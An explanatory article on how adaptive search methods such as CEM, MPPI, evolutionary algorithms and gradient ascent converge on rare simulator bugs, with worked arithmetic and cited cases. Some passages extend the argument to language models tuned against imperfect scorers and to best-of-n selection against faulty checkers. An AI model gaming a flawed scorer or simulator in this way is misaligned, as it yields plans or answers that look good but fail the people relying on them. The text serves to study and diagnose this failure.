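# How adaptive search concentrates on simulator bugs beyond their base rate

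## Simulator bugs, base rates and four kinds of search

Engineers often choose a robot's movements or a machine's design by scoring candidates in a simulator and keeping the best one. Here, a simulator is any program or learned model that predicts the outcome of a candidate plan, design or policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation). Every simulator is wrong somewhere. Even if it is badly wrong about only one candidate in a thousand, a search can return one of those candidates most of the time, because it ranks candidates by predicted score and some errors raise the score.

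### One bad joint angle

Suppose a simulated one-legged robot has to jump as high as it can. The only choice is how far the knee bends before the push-off, from 0 degrees (straight) to 180 (folded flat). The physics is accurate at almost every angle, and the best real jump, 40 centimetres, comes from a bend of 105 degrees. But between 150.00 and 150.18 degrees, a corner of the thigh touches a corner of the shin, the collision code computes an enormous overlap, and the simulator pushes the two parts apart so hard that the robot flies three metres up. A real robot bent to that angle would jump perhaps 20 centimetres.

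The robot is invented, but similar faults have occurred in real simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who run evolutionary algorithms. One concerns Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures built from blocks in the 1990s. When he selected them for jumping, some evolved to knock the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

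The band from 150.00 to 150.18 degrees is the simulator's *bug region*, the set of candidates or states on which it is badly wrong. Slight noise does not count, so an angle whose 40-centimetre jump comes out as 41 is outside the region. The plan's *predicted return*, the score the simulator gives it, is three metres. Its *true return*, the score it gets in the real system or in a reference environment that stands in for it, is 20 centimetres. An *optimistic error* makes a candidate look better than it is, and only errors of this kind attract a search. If the same fault had driven the robot into the floor, every search for high jumps would have ranked those angles last, and the bug could have gone unnoticed for years.

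Whether an error is optimistic depends on the task as well as on the code. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced a collision bug in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. The engine sometimes reports an overlap of about two centimetres between an object and the thin wall of its container when the two are not touching, then throws the object out at several metres per second. This mostly hurts a robot that has to put a can in a basket, but it would help one that has to throw the can. Replaying the recorded actions from the basket task with the ejection slowed down turned 21 of one policy's 40 affected failures into successes and 10 of 19 affected successes into failures.

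### Base rates need a reference distribution

The *base rate*, written ε, is the share of candidates that lie in the bug region under a stated reference distribution. For the jumping robot with knee angles drawn uniformly, ε is 0.18/180, or 0.1%. If the robot instead makes a series of hops, a candidate is a sequence of 50 knee angles, which counts as faulty if any angle falls in the band. With the angles drawn uniformly and independently, the base rate is then 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. The reference could also be the log of walking trials on which the engineers checked the simulator. If the knee never bent past 120 degrees in those trials, the base rate is zero. The code is the same in all three cases, so a claim that the simulator fails 0.1% of the time has to state the reference distribution.

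The rate of the PhysX bug shows the same spread in real data. Zhou and colleagues flagged an ejection in 80 of the 2,060 episodes they ran with one policy over 50 tasks, or 3.9%. On the task of placing a can in a basket, they flagged one in 37 of 90 episodes. When they set the can down, without any robot, at 300 poses close to one that had preceded an ejection, the engine ejected it from 91% of them. None of these tests involved a search for high scores, so the rates differ only because they were measured over different sets of episodes or poses.

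A search starts from one distribution over candidates and usually moves to another. The *contamination fraction*, c, is the share of candidates in the bug region under the search's current distribution, and the *amplification factor* is c/ε. If half of the knee angles a search now proposes lie in the faulty band, c is 0.5 and the factor is 500. Since c cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 1,000 for single angles but only about 20 for the sequences of 50. This is another reason to name the reference. If the walking log is the reference, ε is zero and the factor is undefined. The *density ratio* is how many times likelier a candidate is under the search's distribution than under the reference. The amplification factor is the average density ratio over the bug region, weighted by the reference.

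The plan a search returns can be much more likely to come from the bug region than the average plan it samples. Suppose the search draws 1,000 knee angles uniformly and returns the highest scorer. On average, one angle falls in the band, so c is still 0.1% and the amplification factor is 1. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Since a three-metre launch outscores every legitimate jump, the returned plan also has a 63% chance of coming from the bug region.

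The search can also return faulty plans less often than their base rate. If the bug added only a centimetre to a 20-centimetre jump, faulty candidates would turn up just as often, but the search would never return one. The size of the error affects which plan is returned, but not the base rate. An *adversarial plan* is a returned plan that the simulator predicts will reach the goal but that fails when executed.

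### What each search does with a score

Uniform sampling is the simplest search. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford course lecture, describes a version called random shooting, in which the planner draws many action sequences from a fixed distribution and runs each one through the simulator. Each run produces a *rollout*, the sequence of states that the simulator predicts under those actions. The planner scores each action sequence by adding up the predicted rewards along its rollout, then picks the one with the highest score. As with the 1,000 knee angles above, the scores affect only the final pick, not which candidates are drawn.

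Evolutionary search uses scores to choose where to look next. It needs copying, variation and selection. In software, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, the program copies a data structure that encodes a candidate, perturbs the copies at random, and favours parents that score well on a fitness function. Suppose one knee angle in the first generation lands in the middle of the faulty band. It outscores every other candidate and becomes a parent. If mutations have a standard deviation of one degree, about 7% of its mutated offspring land in the band again, some 70 times the base rate, and any unmutated copy stays there.

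The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) replaces parents and children with a probability distribution. Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, set it out for action sequences:

1. Draw G sequences from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².
2. Run each one through the model and add up its predicted rewards.
3. Keep the K best.
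4. Set μ and σ² to the mean and variance of those K, and repeat.

The *elite fraction*, ρ, is the share of plans kept, K/G. In their toy experiments, they ran 10 rounds, drawing 20 plans and keeping 4 in each, so ρ was 0.2.

Unlike plain evolution, refitting a Gaussian can shift the search toward a bug without making the bug any more likely to be sampled. If the four best knee angles are 100, 105, 110 and, because of the bug, 150.1 degrees, the next Gaussian has a mean of 116 degrees and a standard deviation of about 20. It puts slightly less than 0.1% of its mass in the faulty band. The result would be different if the bug region were wider or contained several elites instead of one.

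*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) is a close relative. It keeps every sample and takes a weighted average, giving a plan with predicted return R a weight proportional to exp(R/λ), where λ sets how strongly high scores are favoured. With λ at half a metre, a three-metre launch weighs about 180 times as much as a 40-centimetre jump. If the samples are one launch and 999 such jumps, spread evenly over all angles, the launch takes 15% of the total weight. It moves the average from 90 degrees to about 99, which is still far from the faulty band. MPPI can therefore return a sound, though distorted, plan even when the best score comes from the bug.

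Gradient ascent uses slopes. It needs a simulator that one can differentiate, which neural networks are by construction. The planner begins with a guess a, computes how the predicted return R would change with each action, and takes a small step uphill:

a ← a + α ∇R(a)

where α is the step size. It repeats this for a set number of steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that CEM gets a single number back from each rollout, while the gradient supplies one number for every dimension of the actions, and that this is why gradients cope better when there are many dimensions. The price is that the method climbs whichever hill it starts on. A knee angle that begins at 60 degrees climbs to 105 and stops there, and a spike at 150 makes no difference unless the slopes on the way lead to it. Planners therefore often run several ascents from different starting points and keep the best.

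*Model-predictive control* (MPC) can use any of these search methods in a loop. The planner searches for a good sequence of actions over the next several steps, executes only the first part, observes the resulting state of the real system, and plans again. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used CEM, gradient ascent and a mixture of the two inside the loop, and *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses gradient ascent. Replanning corrects the starting state for the next search but doesn't change the simulator, so the same simulator errors still affect how the planner ranks candidates.

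### How simulators come to be wrong

People who write physics code by hand use approximations that hold for the motions they expect. Sims first used the Euler method, a crude way of stepping motion forward in time, and it worked until creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the accumulated integration errors propelled them. Lehman and colleagues also report a soft-robot simulator that used longer time steps for smaller bodies, long enough for a foot to sink into the ground between time steps and get pushed back out. In an aircraft-landing simulator, very large forces overflowed the number format and came out as zero.

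The PhysX bug comes from the constant that the collision routine uses as a threshold for discarding triangles as too thin. The threshold does not scale with the size of the objects, so the routine rejects a valid right triangle with legs of 1.8 centimetres. Thin basket walls consist of pieces about that small. A later version of the engine has a far smaller threshold, and using it in the old version cut the number of episodes with an ejection from 18 to 1 when the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations placed the can.

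Learned simulators go wrong in a different way. In the basic recipe, engineers record transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed) and fit a network f to minimize the average of ‖next state − f(state, action)‖² over the record. Because that average covers only recorded data, almost nothing constrains the network where data are sparse. The Stanford lecture illustrates this with a robot whose data come from the slope of a hill. In those data, going right always means going higher, so the planner goes right, but there is a cliff past the top. Errors also build up along a rollout because each prediction is the input to the next. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that after a contact the predicted and real paths can diverge quickly even when each single step is nearly right.

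A model can have a low average error and still contain a small bug region that seriously harms planning. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained networks on five simulated control tasks, with the original physics engine serving as the true environment, and planned through them with CEM inside an MPC loop. In one task, the robot has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The networks reproduced the collisions between ball and cup on ordinary action sequences, but the planner still found sequences in which the ball passed straight through the cup. This happened with an ensemble, several networks trained on the same task whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. The paper gives no base rate for the tunnelling and says the networks modelled the cup's edges imprecisely, so it is unclear how rare the fault was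 before planning. In the humanoid task, by contrast, the plans had the body floating in mid-air, but the networks' predictions were already visibly wrong without any planning, so the bad region was not small.

### The term "model exploitation"

*Model exploitation* occurs when optimization against a simulator raises the predicted score through the simulator's errors and not through real performance. Ibarz and colleagues describe it as a search that finds the states where the model is "erroneously optimistic". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it formally, based on reversed rankings of policies. The phrase has no single inventor. According to the history in that paper, the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" came into reinforcement learning from control theory. Kurutach and colleagues wrote in 2018 of policies "exploiting" the regions where a learned model is uncertain,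 a use of the verb that the history traces to a 1996 paper by Jeff Schneider. The phrase became established after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) use a related term, "planner overfitting", for behaviour optimized to exploit a model's errors.

The definition leaves out some famous cases. When Sims selected creatures for average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Falling does produce speed, so the simulator modeled the motion correctly, and the flaw was in how the creatures were scored.

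Researchers disagree about what causes the failures that involve the simulator. On the selection view, the search causes them, because any procedure that keeps high scorers will accumulate optimistic errors, however rare they were at the start. On the missing-data view, optimization leads to states the training data never covered, where there is no reason to expect the model to be accurate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this view when it treats exploitation as a matter of distribution shift. On the third view, many failures attributed to exploitation have other causes, such as a badly chosen score or a search that stopped at a poor plan.

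## The case that selection multiplies errors

On the selection view, a planner can return a faulty plan just because it selects plans for high scores, even if its training data has no gaps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author preprint about language models tuned against imperfect scorers, makes the same argument and adds that the optimizer doesn't have to represent the scorer's weakness. The best argument for this view is arithmetic, because it gives how fast contamination should grow from a given base rate and when it should not grow at all.

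Without selection, the contamination fraction stays at ε however many samples an engineer draws. For example, an engineer might draw 1,000 knee angles uniformly for the jumping robot, simulate each jump and average the heights. About one of those jumps is a three-metre launch from the faulty band, which raises the average by roughly 3 millimetres. With 10,000 angles there are about ten such launches, and they still raise the average by roughly 3 millimetres.

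### Keeping the best of n

Now the engineer keeps only the highest jump. Call a candidate honest if it lies outside the bug region, and suppose that every faulty candidate outranks every honest one. The calculation that gave a 63% chance of a faulty winner among 1,000 knee angles then works for any n and ε. Over many repeated searches, the contamination fraction among the winners is

c = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

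If ε is 0.001, that probability is 9.5% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 4,600. The amplification factor is close to n when nε is small.

This is also the worst case. Best-of-n sampling is common with language models: a model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses how far this selection shifts the distribution of answers. One step in its proofs uses the ratio (1 − (1 − π)^n)/π, where π is an answer's probability before selection. Selection can multiply that probability by at most this ratio, and does so when the answer ranks above all others. Replacing the answer with a bug region and π with ε gives the amplification factor above.

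The overall shift in the distribution can look modest even when most selected candidates exploit the bug. The shift is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of new to old density under the new distribution. For best-of-n, it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 at n = 1,000. Raising a region's probability from 0.1% to 63% requires a divergence of only 3.7. A cap on divergence therefore has to be quite tight to prevent selection from landing on a rare bug most of the time.

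Selection amplifies ordinary noise much less than it amplifies rare, large errors. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that run CEM on learned visual models. They write a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error, and assume that the errors average zero, do not depend on the real costs and do not affect which plans are in the pool. If the plans' real costs differ little and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the plan with the lowest predicted cost out of N looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The overstatement is about 3.0σ for 100 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000, the number that CEM evaluates in their main experiments. Over the same range, the chance that at least one uniformly drawn plan lands in a bug region covering 0.1% of the search space rises from 9.5%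 to 99.99%.

### When honest candidates compete

Few bugs score higher than every other candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) does not assume that errors always rank first, and treats best-of-n as a contest between the upper tails of two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. It finds four patterns of scaling, including some where accuracy keeps improving as n grows and others where incorrect answers eventually win. With Gaussian scores, the paper finds that incorrect answers can win when their scores have a large variance.

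An invented example shows how sharply the chance of returning a faulty plan can rise as a search grows. Suppose that plans that the simulator handles correctly have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that 0.1% of plans are faulty, with the same mean score but a standard deviation of 2 because the simulator's errors can raise or lower their scores. Among plans that score above 3, about 5% are faulty. The share is 42% above 4 and 96% above 5. Roughly one plan in 700 scores above 3 and one in 150,000 scores above 5, so a search over a few hundred plans would rarely return a faulty one, while a search over a few hundred thousand nearly always would. If the faulty plans' scores had the smaller spread, more search would make the returned plan more reliable.

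The supply of good candidates also matters. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) breaks down the chance of accepting a bad answer by how many good answers the pool contains. For a fixed number of good answers, a larger pool can only raise that chance, since every added answer is bad and might score well. Larger pools usually contain more good answers too, which tends to lower the chance, so the paper makes its claim for hard prompts, where good answers are scarce. The equivalent in planning is a task that very few action sequences solve, so that sequences in the bug region have few good ones to outscore.

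*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a more general result, that an imperfect model's ranking some pair of policies in the wrong order is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. This gives limited support to the selection argument, which depends on errors among the top-scoring policies. The proof shows only that a misranked pair exists somewhere in the set, and such a pair does no harm if both policies score far below the best.

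### Selecting again and again

An evolutionary search repeats the selection every generation. The following recursion is worked out here from the definitions and not quoted from a paper.

Suppose a large population has a contamination fraction c, every faulty candidate outranks every honest one, and the search keeps the top share ρ. If c is smaller than ρ, all the faulty candidates survive the cut and make up c/ρ of the elites. If c is larger, they take every place. The search then produces new candidates from the elites. Let h be the share of a faulty elite's offspring that stay in the bug region, and suppose that honest elites have no faulty offspring. The next contamination fraction is

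c′ = h · min(1, c/ρ)

The division by ρ comes from Bayes's rule, and it has some empirical support from a different field. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) examines language models that attempt a mathematics problem repeatedly until an automatic checker accepts an answer. When correct answers are rare, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is roughly the checker's error rate divided by the pass rate. A problem that takes N attempts to yield an accepted answer has a pass rate of about 1/N, so this chance rises in proportion to N until it nears 1. When human experts rechecked samples of accepted answers, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed. This result covers one round of selection, and the recursion also accounts for the survivors reproducing.

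Starting from a base rate of 0.1% and keeping the top tenth, the recursion gives these contamination fractions:

| Round | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 100% | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0.02% |

If all offspring of faulty parents stay faulty, the whole population is faulty within three rounds and the amplification factor reaches its limit of 1,000. If only half stay faulty, contamination levels off at 50%. Even then, an engineer who executes the best-ranked plan in the final population will execute a faulty one, because every faulty plan outranks every sound one.

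While c is below ρ, each round multiplies it by h/ρ, so contamination grows only if h is greater than ρ. The last column shows the jumping robot, where only about 7% of a faulty parent's mutated offspring stay in the band, too few for the fault to spread when the search keeps a tenth of the population. If the search kept a twentieth, the fault would grow by 40% a round until it levelled off at 7% of the population. If it copied half of the offspring without mutation, h would be about 0.54 and the fault would take over more than half the population. The same bug can die out or dominate depending on search settings unrelated to the simulator.

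When a bug's share of the population grows, rarity delays its takeover very little. With ρ at 0.1 and h at 1, a one-in-a-thousand bug needs three rounds to fill the population and a one-in-a-million bug needs six. By this estimate, an engineer who shrinks the bug region by a factor of 1,000 delays this by three rounds. The estimate probably understates the benefit of the repair, because a smaller region usually has a smaller h, and because the recursion assumes a population large enough to contain the bug at the start. A population of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-million candidate.

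### Takeover time

Researchers on genetic algorithms worked out similar growth laws decades ago to compare selection methods. Their central quantity is the takeover time, which Rudolph, a computer scientist at Dortmund, defines as the expected number of iterations before copies of the best individual fill a population that started with one copy. The definition doesn't require the best individual to be good in reality, so if an individual gets the top score by exploiting a bug, the takeover time measures how long its copies take to fill the population.

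Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, introduced the measure in 1991 and calculated it for several schemes. In tournament selection, the algorithm fills each parent slot by drawing s individuals at random and taking the best of them. A slot goes to an individual outside the top class only if all s draws come from outside it, so if the top class is the bug region, one generation changes the contamination fraction to

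c′ = 1 − (1 − c)^s

This is the best-of-n formula with s in place of n. After t generations it becomes 1 − (1 − ε)^(s^t), so ten generations of two-way tournaments raise contamination as much as a single best-of-1,024 pick. For a population of n, Goldberg and Deb estimate the takeover time as roughly (ln n + ln ln n)/ln s generations. With 1,000 individuals, that is about 13 generations for tournaments of two and 4 for tournaments of ten. Their simulations with populations of 256 agreed well with the equations.

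The size of the error makes no difference in a tournament, as long as the faulty candidate wins. It matters much more in proportionate reproduction, an older scheme in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of faulty to valid candidates by the ratio of their scores. If one candidate in 1,000 launches three metres because of a fault and the rest jump 40 centimetres, the ratio of faulty to valid candidates grows 7.5-fold each generation, and faulty candidates make up 76% of the population after four generations. A fault that produced 41-centimetre jumps would need about 280 generations to reach half the population, compared with about ten under two-way tournaments.

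Goldberg and Deb also have a counterpart to the condition that h exceed ρ. A structure spreads only if its growth from selection, multiplied by the share of copies that survive mutation and recombination, exceeds one. Genitor, an algorithm that replaces the worst individual one at a time, can multiply the best structure by 7.4 per generation, so that structure can spread even if mutation and recombination destroy up to 86% of its copies. Strong selection can therefore maintain bugs that depend on very precise parameters. Goldberg and Deb caution that takeover time assumes the best individual is already present, while a real genetic algorithm first has to assemble it.

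### Exponential weighting

MPPI weights every plan by its cost instead of selecting a set of elites. The algorithm in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) subtracts the lowest cost in the batch from every plan's cost before computing the exponential weights, so the weights depend only on differences in cost. If the simulator overrated every plan by the same amount, the weights would not change.

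The effect on a bug follows from a line of algebra. If a faulty plan's predicted return exceeds an honest plan's by Δ, its weight is exp(Δ/λ) times as large, and weighting a batch turns the odds of faulty to honest plans into

c′/(1 − c′) = exp(Δ/λ) · ε/(1 − ε)

For the jumping robot, Δ is 2.6 metres if all the honest jumps reach 40 centimetres. The launches then hold 1.3% of the weight when the temperature λ is one metre, 15% when it is half a metre, as found earlier, and 97% when it is a quarter of a metre. They reach half the weight when Δ is about λ ln(1/ε), which is 6.9λ for a one-in-a-thousand bug and 13.8λ for a one-in-a-million bug. The one-in-a-million bug is a thousand times rarer but needs only twice the score advantage, provided the batch contains it.

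Some versions of MPPI lower the temperature λ as they run. According to *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026), λ must fall to zero for the method to converge on the true optimum of a deterministic control problem. If the simulator is faulty, that optimum is the faulty simulator's. As λ falls, exp(Δ/λ) grows without limit for any positive Δ. Cooling therefore removes the protection that averaging can give, because it shifts all the weight to the highest-scoring sample in the batch, even if a simulator error produced that score.

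### A method built to find rare events

CEM's history supports the selection view because CEM grew out of a method for estimating the probabilities of rare events, such as failures in a communications network. Reuven Rubinstein developed that method in 1997 and soon found that a small change turned it into an optimizer. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese, Mannor and Rubinstein, 2005) explains both uses.

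The paper's first example is a small network of five links with random lengths. The task is to estimate how often the shortest route from A to B is at least 2 units long, which happens about 13 times in a million. Plain random sampling needed 100 million trials and more than an hour and a half to estimate this to within about 3%. The cross-entropy version draws 1,000 networks, sets a threshold at the shortest-route length that the top tenth exceed, and shifts the sampling distribution towards those networks. It then repeats these steps from the new distribution. Over five rounds, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. After that, 100,000 samples from the shifted distribution gave an equally precise estimate in three seconds.

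Each round, the algorithm keeps a tenth of the samples and learns to produce more like them, which makes the target roughly ten times more likely to be sampled. A probability of 13 in a million is nearly five factors of ten below 1, and the method took five rounds to reach an event that rare. At the same rate, it would reach a one-in-a-million region in about six. De Boer and colleagues recommend keeping between 1% and 10% of samples, so keeping a tenth is ordinary use of the method.

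When used for optimization, the algorithm sets no target in advance and raises its threshold as far as it can. It also drops a correction that the rare-event version uses to keep its probability estimates unbiased. The best solution takes the place of the rare event, so if a bug produces the best score in a simulator, that bug is the rare event the algorithm is designed to reach.

This works only if candidates score higher as they get closer to the target. In the tutorial's second example, the algorithm had to find a hidden string of ten bits, and the score was the number of bits that matched. The algorithm drew 50 strings a round, kept the top tenth, and settled on the right string after three rounds, although a random guess is right once in 1,024 times. Each correct bit raised the score, so partly correct strings led to better ones. If the score had been 1 for the full string and 0 for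 everything else, the first 50 guesses would have had a 5% chance of including the right string, and if they had missed it, their scores would have been no help in choosing the next ones.

Simulator bugs can be of either kind. The integration errors that propelled Karl Sims's twitching creatures probably grew with the speed of the twitch, so a slightly faster twitch would have earned a slightly better score, and selection could have increased the speed step by step. The knee's error doesn't grow gradually like this. At 149 degrees, outside the faulty band, the simulator is accurate and the predicted jump is no better than a real one.

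Once CEM has converged on a solution, it rarely moves to another. De Boer and colleagues observed in many applications that the sampling distribution shrank until it produced only one solution. When solutions are strings of bits, a bit whose probability reaches 0 or 1 tends to stay there. They therefore recommend moving only part of the way to the new distribution in each round, with a step between 0.4 and 0.9. In the recursion, a distribution that has collapsed inside the bug region has an h of 1.

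### Where the arithmetic stops applying

The search may never sample the bug. Drawing 9,000 plans uniformly gives less than a 1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million region, and a CEM planner soon stops drawing uniformly. Jia and colleagues have direct evidence that CEM misses regions its own score favours. In their PushT task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The planner failed in 34 of 96 test episodes with the learned model DINO-WM. In 29 of those failures, the model gave a known correct plan a better score than any of the 9,000 plans CEM had tried. CEM selects plans only by score, so it would miss an equally isolated bug in the same way. More dimensions make this worse. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' toy environment, where the simulator was exact, CEM collected markedly less reward as the number of action dimensions rose from 2 to 20.

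The error may also make a candidate look worse than it is. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that, for a scorer that only accepts or rejects, more samples fully compensate for false rejections, which make each draw less likely to succeed, but false acceptances remain a problem at any n. The claim about false rejections holds if the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. When both errors occur, false rejections raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 30% of answers are right and the scorer accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about 10% of accepted answers are wrong. If the scorer also rejects half of the right answers, the figure rises to 19%, however many answers the search draws. Search does not concentrate on pessimistic errors, but when they affect candidates that would otherwise be scored accurately, overrated candidates are more likely to be selected.

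The most serious gap in the recursion is that it assumes each elite has its own offspring, whereas CEM fits one Gaussian to all the elites together. This can leave a bug no more likely to be sampled than before. Suppose a share f of the elites sits at the bug and the rest are clustered far away. The bug is then √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from the new mean, however far apart the two groups are. With one faulty elite in ten, that is three standard deviations. If nine elites bend the knee to about 105 degrees and one to 150, each sample in the next round has a 0.006% chance of landing in the faulty band, well under the base rate of 0.1%. In a plan with many dimensions, the chance shrinks much further, because the bug can be three standard deviations away in each of them.

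Refitting can undo the selection even when every elite is faulty. Take the robot that makes 50 hops, where uniform sampling gives a faulty sequence 4.9% of the time, and suppose that a single launch ranks a sequence above all those without one. A planner with Jia and colleagues' settings draws 300 sequences and keeps 10. About 15 of the 300 will be faulty, so all ten elites will be too. But the launches fall on different hops, so for any given hop at most one or two of the elites have an angle in the band, and the other angles are scattered. The refitted Gaussian stays broad, and between 3% and 4% of the next batch is faulty, slightly less than in the first. Errors do multiply over rounds when many of the elites have a launch on the same hop, for instance because the bug region is wide or because the fault raises the score only on one particular hop. The mean of their angles on that hop then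 lies in or near the region, and the variance shrinks around it. How often learned simulators have such bugs is an empirical question, as is whether plans get worse over successive CEM rounds.

Depending on how a planner chooses the plan to execute, a bug can determine that plan even after the search has moved away from it. *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (Amos and Yarats, 2020) defines CEM's output as the mean of the final distribution, and the planner that Jia and colleagues tested executes that mean, which one stray sample barely moves. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' hybrid of CEM and gradient steps keeps its best plans from round to round and executes the top scorer at the end. Suppose a planner that keeps its best plan draws 300 candidates uniformly in the first round, and a bug region covering 0.1% of the plan space outranks everything else. The region then has a 26% chance of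 supplying the final plan from that round alone, even if the sampling distribution moves away from it immediately afterwards.

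## How gradient ascent and replanning enter a bug region and stay there

A planner that only samples and selects can return a candidate from the bug region only if it samples one there. Gradient ascent can start from a candidate that the simulator scores correctly and climb into the region. The risk of ending up there depends on how many starting points lead uphill into the region, and there can be many even when the region is very small.

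### The basin and the bug

Rinnooy Kan and Timmer, in *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part I*, define a local optimum's region of attraction, more commonly called its *basin of attraction*, as the set of points from which a given local search converges to it. When a planner draws points uniformly, its chance of hitting a target on each draw is the target's share of the space. If it then runs a local search from the point it drew, its chance of ending at a given optimum is the basin's share of the space.

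Suppose a machine has one setting, which runs from 0 to 100. Its real performance is highest at 40 and has a lower peak at 90, with slopes that rise from 80 and 100. Between 89.5 and 90.5, a simulator bug adds a huge bonus to the score. The bug covers 1% of the range, and the simulator is accurate everywhere else. An ascent that starts between 80 and 100 follows the real slope towards 90 and into the bug, as long as its steps are too short to jump over it. An ascent that starts below 80 leads to 40. The bug's basin, meaning the starting points that lead into it, therefore covers 20% of the range.

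One ascent from a random start ends in the bug 20% of the time, while a single random draw lands there 1% of the time. With ten ascents, the chance that at least one ends in the bug is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, compared with 9.6% for ten random draws. If the bug outscores every legitimate plan, a planner that keeps the best of the ten ascents returns the bug whenever one of them reaches it. In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) ran 1,000 ascents per plan on their harder maps. With that many, a basin covering just 0.5% of the space would produce the top-scoring plan 99% of the time.

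Running gradient ascent from more starting points helps if the bug scores less than the best plan that doesn't use it. Suppose the bug's bonus is small enough that the lower hill stays below the peak at 40. A large uniform search would almost never return the faulty setting, but a single ascent still ends there 20% of the time because it compares each setting only with its close neighbours. If the planner runs ten ascents and keeps the best result, it returns the faulty setting only when all ten start in the lower hill's basin, which happens about once in ten million searches.

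A bug has almost no basin if its edges are sharp and the correct scores around it rise with distance from it in every direction. Hand-written collision code often produces sharp edges. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues made the obstacles in their toy environment ten times stiffer, the slope jumped at the obstacles' edges and plain gradient ascent got stuck. A neural network's predictions usually change more gradually, so an error at one point tends to make nearby predictions slope toward it, which gives the bug a wider basin.

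Engineers can estimate how much of the space leads to optima they have not yet seen. If N ascents from uniform starts end at w different optima, Rinnooy Kan and Timmer give w(w + 1)/(N(N − 1)) as the expected share of the space covered by the basins of the unseen optima. If the ascents find two optima, that share is 6.7% after ten ascents and 0.06% after a hundred. The formula assumes that every number of optima was equally likely beforehand, and so was every way of dividing the space among them.

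### Why the ascent keeps going

Gradient ascent stops at a real peak because the slope there is zero, but a bug region may have no peak. Suppose a robot throws a ball 12x − x² metres at motor setting x. The distance falls at high settings because the grip slips, so the best setting is 6, which gives 36 metres. The engineers recorded throws only at settings from 0 to 4, and their model matches those throws exactly. Beyond 4, the model continues in a straight line with the slope it had at 4, so it predicts 32 + 4(x − 4) metres. With a step size α of 0.25, each step of gradient ascent from setting 4 onward raises the setting by 1.

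| Steps past the data | Setting | Predicted throw (m) | True throw (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 5 | 36 | 35 |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 48 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 56 | 20 |
| 8 | 12 | 64 | 0 |

Each step past the data adds 4 metres to the predicted throw. The first two steps also lengthen the true throw, but each later step shortens it by more than the step before. The predicted throw exceeds the true one by (x − 4)², so the error grows faster as the ascent continues. Since the predicted slope never changes, the ascent stops only when it runs out of steps or reaches the motor's limit.

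Many neural networks extrapolate in roughly this way. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes linear in any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that this happens almost immediately outside the range of the training data, and proved a version of the result for networks with two layers. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate the result. It applies to ReLU networks, and the proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of what gradient descent converges to. If a network's units level off at large inputs, its output would probably flatten out too, which would slow the ascent.

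Even with ReLU units, the predicted return can slope downwards away from the data, and gradient ascent then turns back. This protection weakens as plans get longer. A piecewise linear prediction has an upper limit only if it stops rising in every direction away from the data. A plan with 50 steps and several motors has hundreds of dimensions, so there are many directions in which the prediction could keep rising.

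An engineer could cap the throwing robot's setting at 4, and the ascent would then stop where the model is accurate. Caps work less well for sequences of actions. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found failing plans in which every action was within the range of the training data but the model mispredicted the sequence as a whole.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) uses this behaviour to train models that score designs. It runs several steps of gradient ascent from training examples to find inputs whose predicted value may be far too high, then trains the model further to lower its predictions for them.

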